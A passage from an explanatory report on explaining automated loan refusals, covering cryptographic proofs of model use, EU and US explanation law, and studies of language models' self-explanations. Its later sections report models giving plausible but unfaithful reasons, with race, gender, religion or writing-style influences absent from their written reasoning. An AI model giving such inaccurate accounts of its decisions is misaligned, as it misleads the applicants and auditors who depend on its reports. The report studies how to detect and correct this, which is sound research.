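Cryptography can prevent such switches while keeping the model secret. The lender first publishes a *commitment*, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and the lender cannot later produce different weights that match it.

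The lender must then show that it used the committed model for a particular applicant. It can do this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* introduces the idea with a program that decides who is eligible for a benefit.

 In that 2025 paper, the secret is a citizen's income, so she could prove that she qualifies without revealing what she earns.

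Yadav and colleagues apply both tools to LIME, which fits a simple model to similar cases. Their system, ExpProof, works as follows.

1. The lender commits to its model's weights and to a secret random number. It also commits to LIME's settings or publishes them.
2. The applicant sends her inputs and a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which similar cases LIME tries, so the lender can't pick convenient ones.
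3. The lender runs the model on those cases, fits the explanation, and sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. Her software checks the proof against the commitment.

Repeating the whole fitting process inside the proof would be slow, so the lender proves only that its answer is close to the best one. Let l(w) be the error of the lender's explanation w, and l(w*) the lowest error possible. A standard technique gives a number g that is never higher than l(w*), which means that

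l(w) − l(w*) ≤ l(w) − g

If the right-hand side is small, the lender's explanation must be nearly as good as the best one, even though nobody has calculated w*.

In tests with standard LIME on neural networks with only two layers of 16 units, making a proof took up to about 90 seconds on a large server, and checking it took about an eighth of a second. That is fast enough for a refusal letter, but these times are a poor guide to how long proofs would take for much larger models.

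The proof shows only that the lender followed the method, and the resulting explanation may still be useless. Suppose LIME tries only cases in which the applicant's income and debt differ by up to €5,000 and her age stays the same. The best of these scores 9 − 1.5 − 4 = 3.5, so the model refuses them all, and LIME has no differences to explain. The lender could still attach a valid proof to this empty explanation. Yadav and colleagues therefore built a version that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model's behaviour there. Its proofs take nearly five minutes.

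ExpProof makes pre-registration enforceable, because a lender that has committed to its settings can't quietly change them for an awkward case. But it doesn't detect a model trained to produce innocent-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this requires a proof of how the lender trained the model.

*ZKBoost* (2026) describes such a proof for XGBoost, a method that builds a model from many decision trees. The lender proves that it knows a dataset from which the stated training procedure produces the committed model, without revealing either the data or the model. The proof would expose a lender that had secretly altered the procedure. It would not show that the records were accurate or fair, so a model that learned its age penalty from biased records could pass.

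For the applicant near retirement, a proof about the decision may be more useful than a proof about the explanation. An auditor could test the committed model for its use of age and publish the result. With each refusal, the lender could then prove that it had used the model the auditor tested. The applicant could learn about the 4-point penalty from the audit even if her letter mentioned only income, provided the auditor had thought to test for age.

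## What the law requires to be explained

A lender may be legally required to disclose its retirement penalty even if it would prefer not to. The main rules on explaining decisions to individuals each require something different, and none of those in the table requires a lender to advise applicants on how to get approved next time.

| Rule | Who owes the explanation | When | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
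| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever made the automated decision, or a score that largely settled it | When the person asks | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | When the consumer asks, if the credit check involved automated processing | How the assessment worked and affected the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the AI system | When the person asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
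| Regulation B (United States) | The lender | Normally within 30 days of a complete application | The specific principal reasons |

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars long disagreed about whether this created a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people do have this right.

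The case began when a mobile phone operator refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency later gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But this information suggested that her credit was very good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

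An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had complied, although the agency had told CK nothing more. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

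The Court of Justice held, without adopting the list, that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The agency has to tell her which of her personal data it used, even if its calculations are complicated.

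The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. If the agency's real assessment differed from the result of the equal weighting it described, the agency has to explain how it reached the real assessment. The Court read the law this way because people can't properly use their GDPR rights to contest an automated decision and put their own view unless they understand the reasons for it.

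### Whether a letter about income would be enough

A remark in the judgment also seems to favour counterfactuals. The national court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. A lender might conclude that it only has to write "with €15,000 more income you would have been approved".

A letter that explains only the role of income probably doesn't comply. The Court referred to variation in "the personal data taken into account", which in the loan formula means income, debt and age. The letter covers one of the three and doesn't show the applicant which of her data the lender used. It also doesn't help her contest the age penalty, although the right exists mainly to let people contest decisions. It would be much safer for the lender to send a table of what would have happened with a different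 income, debt or age. So counterfactual explanations can probably satisfy the GDPR, but a recourse explanation will often fail because it leaves out whatever the person cannot change.

The other kinds of explanation can be judged in the same way:

- *The formula.* The Court objected to the mere communication of a complex one. The loan formula is short, so the lender could probably print it with the sum 8 − 2 − 4 = 2, the threshold of 5 and a sentence about each input.
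- *A feature attribution.* This could also work, provided the lender names the comparison it used.
- *A surrogate model.* A letter would fail if it cited an input that only the surrogate uses, since the lender never applied that input.

The law is less clear about how much of a model's internal computation the lender has to describe. The judgment rules out a detailed account of every step. But the Court noted that the GDPR covers personal data that an organisation generates itself. So if the lender's program estimates how many years of salary the applicant has left, she would have a good argument for seeing that estimate.

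### Checking the explanation

The Vienna court had also asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can verify that the decision was based on it. It feared that organisations could otherwise give false explanations without consequence. The Court of Justice required a true explanation but didn't give people a way to check it. It noted that people have a separate right to see their data, which helps them spot a wrong income figure but not a false account of the model.

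An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

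This puts the evidence before someone better able to test it, since Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a person who knows only her own case cannot expose a false rule. But a dishonest lender can send a short, believable letter instead of claiming secrecy, and nobody will examine the model unless the applicant complains or the authority uses its own power to demand information.

### When another company supplies the score

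The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing. This could leave a gap in coverage when lenders buy their scores from a credit agency, as many do. The lender could say that one of its employees made the decision, and the agency could say that it had only supplied a number.

The Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), about a German credit agency. As Górski (2026) explains in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The agency must then provide the explanation. This is why CK could seek one from Dun & Bradstreet, even though it was her phone company that refused her.

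The arrangement has a practical weakness, because the agency may not know how the lender uses the score. Suppose an agency gives a loan applicant a score of 2 and the lender requires a 5. The agency can explain how age and debt lowered the score, but it might not know that the lender would have approved a 5. The SCHUFA ruling also doesn't help the applicant if the lender treats the score as one minor consideration among several.

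### Consumer credit

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, requires lenders to explain credit checks for ordinary consumer loans if the checks involve automated processing of personal data. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. A lender can't avoid this duty by having an employee approve each refusal. The consumer can also express her own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

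Górski thinks the content of this right is vague. "Logic" could mean anything from a notice that the lender used an AI system to a full set of equations. He regards the GDPR as an important guide because its wording is similar. If courts agree, lenders will probably also have to explain the procedure they actually applied. The reference to effects on the decision should at least mean that a general description of how the model treats people is not enough.

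Advice such as a target income doesn't satisfy Article 18(8) either, because it doesn't explain the assessment. But an explanation of the assessment may give the applicant near retirement a further reason to complain. The directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The lender would have to argue that being near retirement is a relevant financial or economic circumstance, for example because incomes usually fall after retirement. She could reply that the lender should then ask about her expected income.

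The directive is not a complete solution. It works through national laws, which may differ, and it doesn't cover mortgages.

### Whether Article 86 reaches credit scoring

The EU's AI Act contains its own right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a *high-risk* AI system, a legal category that covers listed uses in areas such as hiring, education and public benefits. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

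The required explanation combines a short account of the procedure with something close to reasons for the decision. The applicant near retirement could expect to learn that a model scored her, whether an employee could overrule it, and that her age, income and debt determined the result, but she could not demand advice.

Sources disagree about whether she could use Article 86. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, confirms that credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses. The only exception in that entry is for systems that detect financial fraud. But under Article 86(3), the right applies "only to the extent that" other EU law doesn't already provide it. Górski concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides the right. Similarly, *Consumers’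 right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, states that Article 86 will not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does.

Both readings are too absolute. The phrase "to the extent" suggests comparing the rights case by case rather than excluding a whole industry. For an ordinary consumer loan, Górski is probably right in practice, since Article 18(8) gives the applicant almost everything that Article 86 would. But the directive doesn't cover mortgages, and the GDPR's right may not apply to one if an employee makes a real decision and gives the model's score only modest weight. The applicant can then rely on Article 86. Credit scoring therefore falls within Article 86, but the article adds a right only where other EU law doesn't give the applicant an equivalent explanation.

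The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so the loan formula might not qualify if the lender's staff chose the weights 2, −1 and −4 by hand. The GDPR would still apply to it.

BEUC wants Article 86 to require much more than its text plainly does. It argues that an explanation should let people spot breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse a request. These duties would be useful, but the article mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and an applicant could learn both without finding out whether anyone had tested the model for bias.

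### Whether the 2026 omnibus postponed it

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both the right to an explanation in Article 86 and most of the rules on high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed many of the high-risk rules. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry body Leaseurope, describes the Act's provisions for high-risk systems as moving to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into products. A reader could easily assume that Article 86 moved with them.

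Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The omnibus delays only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, apart from one paragraph. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the omnibus changes neither its text nor its application date.

Two other provisions make Article 86 much less useful than that date suggests. Article 6(2), which classifies the listed uses as high-risk, is in one of the delayed sections. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 doesn't cover any of them yet. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which is already in force, and that the legislators named the parts they wanted to delay. Her answer seems reasonable, but the text doesn't settle the point.

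The lender has a stronger argument in the amended Article 111(2), which covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before "the date of application of Chapter III". Apart from its list of banned practices, the Act applies to companies that supply or use these systems only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. If that date is 2 December 2027, every credit-scoring system now in use predates it. Read literally, the article means that no lender using one yet owes an explanation under Article 86.

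The applicant could object that the omnibus's preamble presents this as a grace period before "the relevant provisions" apply, and that Article 86 already applies. But her argument is difficult to make because the operative text refers to Chapter III. The best reading is therefore that the omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but that most people refused credit will probably be unable to rely on it before December 2027. A private lender that leaves its system unchanged may avoid it for longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged.

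The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive have no such exemption for old models, so they are the better basis for a request for an explanation today. Article 86 will probably matter more in hiring, which has no equivalent of the credit directive and where an employer may use a model to rank candidates but leave the final choice to a manager.

### Principal reasons in the United States

US law requires less detail, but lenders must notify applicants without being asked. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

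The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. This is a faithfulness requirement too, though coarser than the European one. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

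A notice can satisfy Regulation B without containing any useful advice. Cheon and colleagues found that lists of up to four inputs seldom include one that the person could change to get approved. A recourse letter, however, may not meet the regulation's requirements. For example, "You need €15,000 more income" doesn't meet them for the applicant near retirement, because it omits the largest penalty in her score.

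The commentary lets lenders choose among methods for picking the reasons. One method compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, and another with people who only just passed. Suppose the average applicant has an income of €50,000 and a debt of €10,000, people who just pass have an income of €35,000 and a debt of €20,000, and both groups have many years until retirement. The table shows how many points she lost on each input compared with each group.

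| Comparison | Retirement | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Applicants who just passed | 4 | None (she gained 1) | 0 |

The letter would list retirement, income and debt under the first method, but only retirement under the second. Both lists are faithful to the model, and in this case neither hides her age. A lender doesn't have to tell her which comparison it made.

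The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age, but the system may not count an older applicant's age against her, and Regulation B sets the threshold at 62. If a system counts age against a 63-year-old applicant, an honest letter giving the reasons would disclose a violation and could get the lender into serious trouble. The duty to give reasons is valuable because it can expose such violations, but this also gives the lender a strong motive not to comply.

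The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In 2022 it warned that lenders could not fail to give a reason on the grounds that their model was too opaque to understand. In 2023 it said that they could not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it didn't reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

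The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but didn't change the regulation. A lender that can't identify its principal reasons still can't state them as required, so a court could reach the first circular's conclusion from the regulation's text alone. But lenders no longer have a clear official warning, and applicants can't cite one. States can also make their own rules on automated decisions, and those in Colorado's SB 26-189 take effect on 1 January 2027.

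### Asking for a justification instead

Górski thinks that even a generous right to a technical explanation would disappoint consumers. Methods such as SHAP and LIME were built to help developers find faults, and in experiments by Górski and his colleagues, lawyers found the results alien to how they normally reason. A lender that passes such results on to its customers can meet the formal requirement without telling them anything they can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

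Górski thinks the law should require a *justification*, a reasoned argument that connects the facts of the case to the relevant laws and contract terms. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. Nobody expects a judge to describe her brain activity or her train of thought. The parties want reasons they can examine and appeal against. A judge who relied on an expert cannot simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to do more than cite the score.

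A faithful explanation does not justify the decision. If a lender tells an applicant "Your age took off 4 points", she learns what the lender did but not why it thinks it was entitled to do it. To justify the penalty, the lender would need to cite evidence that people near retirement repay less often and show that the law allows it to use that evidence. The applicant could then challenge either claim.

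A lender can write a good justification for a decision it made on other grounds. It could defend refusing an applicant a loan by citing her €20,000 of debt and its policy of lending responsibly. Every fact it cites might be true and its argument might be sound, even though a younger applicant with the same income and debt would have got the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible but unfaithful explanations applies fully here, because a justification is meant to persuade.

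The comparison with judges also has limits. A judge's written reasons are the official basis of the judgment, and a higher court can overturn the judgment if the reasons are bad. When a lender adds reasons to a model's output, the model will go on refusing similar applicants whatever reasons the lender writes. The comparison works better if an employee reconsiders the application from the beginning and is free to approve it, because the written reasons are then the grounds on which someone made the decision.

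In *Dun & Bradstreet*, which Górski does not discuss, the Court agreed with his view that a complex formula is no use to a consumer, but it still required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". This suggests that a lender should have to meet both demands, first stating truthfully what its model did and then justifying it. In the loan example, the lender would have to disclose the 4 points before defending them.

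Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods. He acknowledges that the results might only seem convincing and that such models can present false information as fact. He therefore proposes adding a layer of logical rules written by experts. Those rules would have to check each draft against both the law and what the scoring model did. Otherwise, the lender would just have a cheaper way to produce the letter about debt.

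## Language models explaining their own decisions

A lender could ask a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to approve or refuse a loan application and then to explain its decision. The model writes this *self-explanation* as it writes any other text, by predicting each word from the text before it. To compute a counterfactual or a feature attribution, the lender has to run the model on altered applications, so the result depends on how the model responds to them. A self-explanation involves no such check, so it could cite an applicant's debt when the model refused her because of her age.

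In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. They also point out that asking for an explanation can change the decision. Their claim about access rests on argument rather than measurement, and experimental results are more mixed.

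### A true reason that doesn't help

Explaining a refusal should be easier when a separate system made the decision by written rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested language models on this task. A rule system refuses a request, and the model explains the refusal after reading the rules and the request.

In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. The model Gemma-4-12B wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. This explanation is true, but if the family brought its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

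Arunkumar says such an explanation lacks *recourse validity*. An explanation has this property if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. If a *reason* is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the refusal, an explanation has recourse validity exactly when it cites at least one fact from every reason, not counting the request itself. The family's two reasons had no fact in common, so the explanation needed to cite a fact from each. Recourse validity is a weaker requirement than validity because the explanation doesn't have to state which change would work.

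Arunkumar turned seven real sets of rules into small programs. Four control access to documents and software, and three decide who can get food assistance, public housing or student aid in the United States. In six of the seven, citing one true reason for a refusal almost never gave recourse when several applied. Twenty language models then explained the refusals, answering each prompt five times. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model picked out the facts each explanation cited, and the programs checked whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. The table gives results for some of the models on 210 refusals chosen because they had several reasons.

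| Model | Gave a reason the rule system used | Recourse validity | Recourse validity when asked for every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 23% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 31% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 92% | 40% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 92% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 99% | 99% |

Gemma-3-12B gave a genuine reason more often than Gemma-4-31B did, but its explanations were far less likely to offer valid recourse. Whether an explanation gave a genuine reason did not help predict whether it offered valid recourse, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who checks only that refusal letters are true would therefore miss the lack of valid recourse.

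Using a language model as the auditor helps only if it is asked the right question. Three models rated the explanations from 1 to 5 and gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 for correctness. GPT-6 Luna's correctness ratings scored 0.62 at predicting recourse validity. Its ratings of whether acting on the explanation would work scored 0.97, but the same ratings from Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker model, scored 0.67.

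Even strong models had trouble when a refusal had many reasons. Average recourse validity fell from 99% with two reasons to 84% with four or more for five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and from 59% to 12% for the small open models, whose weights anyone can download. On the hardest refusals, more computing effort raised validity from 76% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but only from 76% to 78% for Claude Haiku 4.5. There were just 34 of these refusals, so small differences between models mean little. Arunkumar also notes that US lenders who follow the official advice to give no more than about four reasons in a credit notice can leave out one that would still block the applicant.

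Recourse validity also overstates how useful the explanations are. When three small models had to tell people exactly what to change, 81% to 86% of their answers proposed a specific change, but making it reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases. Thirteen models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, also explained refusals to the people who had made the requests, and their suggestions worked as written in 8% to 56% of explanations. These models were asked only why the request had failed, so the figures may understate how well they can give advice when asked for it.

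Access to the rules gave the models in this study a large advantage. When Arunkumar withheld the rules, Gemma-4-31B's recourse validity fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing. A language model that makes a decision itself usually has no such rules to consult afterwards.

### Counterfactuals that overshoot or fall short

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could say what would change their own decisions. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had two to four inputs and fewer than 2,000 possible cases. The researchers asked each model about every case, so they knew exactly where its predictions changed.

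They then asked the model to alter a case so that it would have made the opposite prediction, and put the altered case to it in a new conversation. For each counterfactual x′ that flipped the prediction, they calculated

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, nearest case that flips the prediction)

The distance d runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the full span of the data. OpenAI's o3 flipped its own prediction every time, but overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked how a cheaper house could pass $1.5 million, it described the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This is a valid counterfactual, but it reveals almost nothing about the point at which o3's prediction changes.

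When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. Average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only about 15% of answers were the nearest case that worked.

A language model could tell the loan applicant who needs an income of €55,000 that she would have been approved with €500,000, which is true but useless because it is far more than she needs. Telling her that €42,000 would have been enough is worse because it is false, and she might earn the extra €2,000, reapply and be rejected again.

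Mayne and colleagues investigated why the models' counterfactuals failed. A likely cause is that the models didn't consider how they themselves would respond. In 30 samples of written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the model never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case, though telling it to do so raised its validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation. Inconsistent predictions didn't explain the failures of Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, since 91% of its failed counterfactuals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Bad arithmetic didn't explain the failures of o3, which got every question right in a separate test of comparing distances.

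Larger models may do better on text. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to change the model's own classification of the text. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Asking a model to identify the key evidence first made its edits less faithful, since they changed the classification less often, even though they were smaller and closer to what human annotators had marked.

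Changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review is probably easier than finding an income threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues also did not measure how much larger the edits were than the smallest edit that would have changed the decision. Their models came from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which are no newer than those in the 2025 study. Neither set of results shows how well the strongest models of late 2026 can identify their own thresholds.

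A lender can find the income threshold without relying on the model's knowledge of its own decisions. If the model rejects an application with an income of €40,000 but approves the same application with €500,000, the lender can test the midpoint and keep halving the gap. Nine queries would locate the threshold to within €1,000, as long as the model answers consistently and its decision changes only once in that range. The result is a computed counterfactual that uses the model's self-explanation only as a starting point.

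### What self-explanations reveal

Self-explanations do better on forward simulation, which tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a second model as the observer. It sees the first model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

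normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the second model's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of its 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative gain means they mislead the model.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the paired questions differed in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points in plain accuracy.

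Any sensible explanation might help with such predictions, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced larger gains in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. This is evidence that models have some access to how they decide, but the part of the gain that depends on self-knowledge seems small, since another model's explanations provided most of it.

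Some explanations were seriously misleading. For the models examined in detail, in 6% to 15% of cases, all five predicting models were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

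These results are compatible with the failures on exact counterfactuals, because an explanation can correctly indicate that a model counts debt against people without identifying how much debt leads to a refusal. An applicant could reasonably use a self-explanation to guess which of her circumstances mattered, but she shouldn't treat a figure in it as a target.

### Hiring bias missing from the stated reasons

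A good average can also hide a small influence that matters a great deal legally. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

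Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of three commercial models for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a justification. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic details changed, and found no acknowledgment of those details in its reasoning.

Evidence of the influence was available inside other models. In four open models, the researchers compared average activations for inputs associated with different races or genders. The difference gave a direction u in the space of activations. They then adjusted each set of activations v as the model ran:

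v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups, so the adjustment puts every candidate at the same neutral position along u. The researchers made one such adjustment for race and one for gender. Bias fell below 2.5% in every setting and usually below 1%. The method also reduced bias when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, although they had derived the directions from a separate, synthetic dataset.

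This is good evidence that the open models represented race and gender internally and that those representations affected their decisions. But the searches of written reasoning covered commercial models, whose activations the researchers couldn't change. The study therefore doesn't show, in any single model, both that internal representations of race and gender affected decisions and that the written reasoning failed to mention them.

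An auditor can find influences that a model's explanations omit without inspecting the model's internals. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model suggest details that might affect decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They created two versions of each application that differed in one such detail, and asked seven models to decide on both. A detail counted as an unstated bias if it shifted a model's decisions significantly in one direction but the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

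Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often than informal ones, also usually without citing the style. A refused applicant who read Gemma's reasoning would probably not learn that rewriting her application more formally might help, or that she had grounds to complain that her writing style influenced the decision.

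Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic influence, whether or not it is unfair. Each model answered each version only once, so a single changed decision could be due to chance, and the conclusions rest on totals. The method may also miss some biases because it counts a factor as cited even if the model dismisses it. A model could write that religion is irrelevant and still let it affect the decision, and the bias would go undetected. Biases of this size alter only a few decisions in a hundred, so they would barely change a simulatability gain.

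### Training models to mention what influenced them

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train models to disclose such influences. Their test inserts something into a question and checks two things. *Influence* is 1 if the insertion changes the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Mention* is 1 if the explanation refers to the insertion and 0 otherwise. For example, a question describes a man called Jordan who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer about his motive from being helpful to taking credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy. The score for a whole dataset is

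Phi-CCT = correlation(influence, mention)

Suppose 50 of 100 insertions change the answer. If the model mentions 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, scores zero.

The researchers first trained two models with 8 billion parameters to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had affected their decision. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still didn't mention the influences. The second approach used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had affected its decision or left out one that hadn't. With randomly inserted words, Llama3.1-8B scored 0.54 and Qwen3-8B 0.40 after this training. With hints such as "my teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports 0.66 and 0.61. It gives the same two scores for the yes-or-no training,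 so one pair may be a mistake.

Training a model to disclose one kind of influence hardly helped it disclose another. Llama3.1-8B reached only 0.18 on hints after training on random words, and Qwen3-8B showed no comparable transfer. A lender therefore couldn't expect a model trained to disclose that it followed hints to also disclose that it penalised older applicants. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions were influential before training and never updated the labels, so some of the improvement could come from the models' decisions shifting to fit the labels rather than from better disclosure.

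Another method changes the decision to fit the explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from earlier research in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of trials, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations never gave gender as a reason. The paper's method has a second model delete every fact that the explanation doesn't give as a reason, and then asks the first model to decide again in a new conversation.

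In a test with planted hints, the method raised the correlation between a fact's effect on the answer and how often explanations cited it as a reason from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. It needs no access to a model's weights, but it assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out should play no part in the decision. If a model justified refusing the loan applicant by citing only her debt, the method would delete her age, which may be welcome, but also her income. It also produces a new decision without explaining the old one, so an applicant whom a lender has already refused can't use it to learn why.

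### Computing the reasons and letting the model write them up

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using language models to put faithful but technical explanations into plain words. They warn that a model may omit or invent causes, and recommend verifying the text. Part of Arunkumar's study supports both the suggestion and the warning. Three small models had recourse validity of 23% to 40% with the standard prompt, and averaged 95% when the prompt listed every reason for the refusal. But when the prompt listed the smallest change that would work, the models' advice worked as written in only 30% to 69% of cases.

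If a language model made the decision itself, the lender has no ready list of reasons to put in the prompt. The lender would have to change the applicant's age, income and debt one at a time and request a new decision after each change, repeating each request several times in case the answers vary. The letter could then report those results, whatever explanation the model generated.

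## What each kind of explanation tells a regulator about an AI agent

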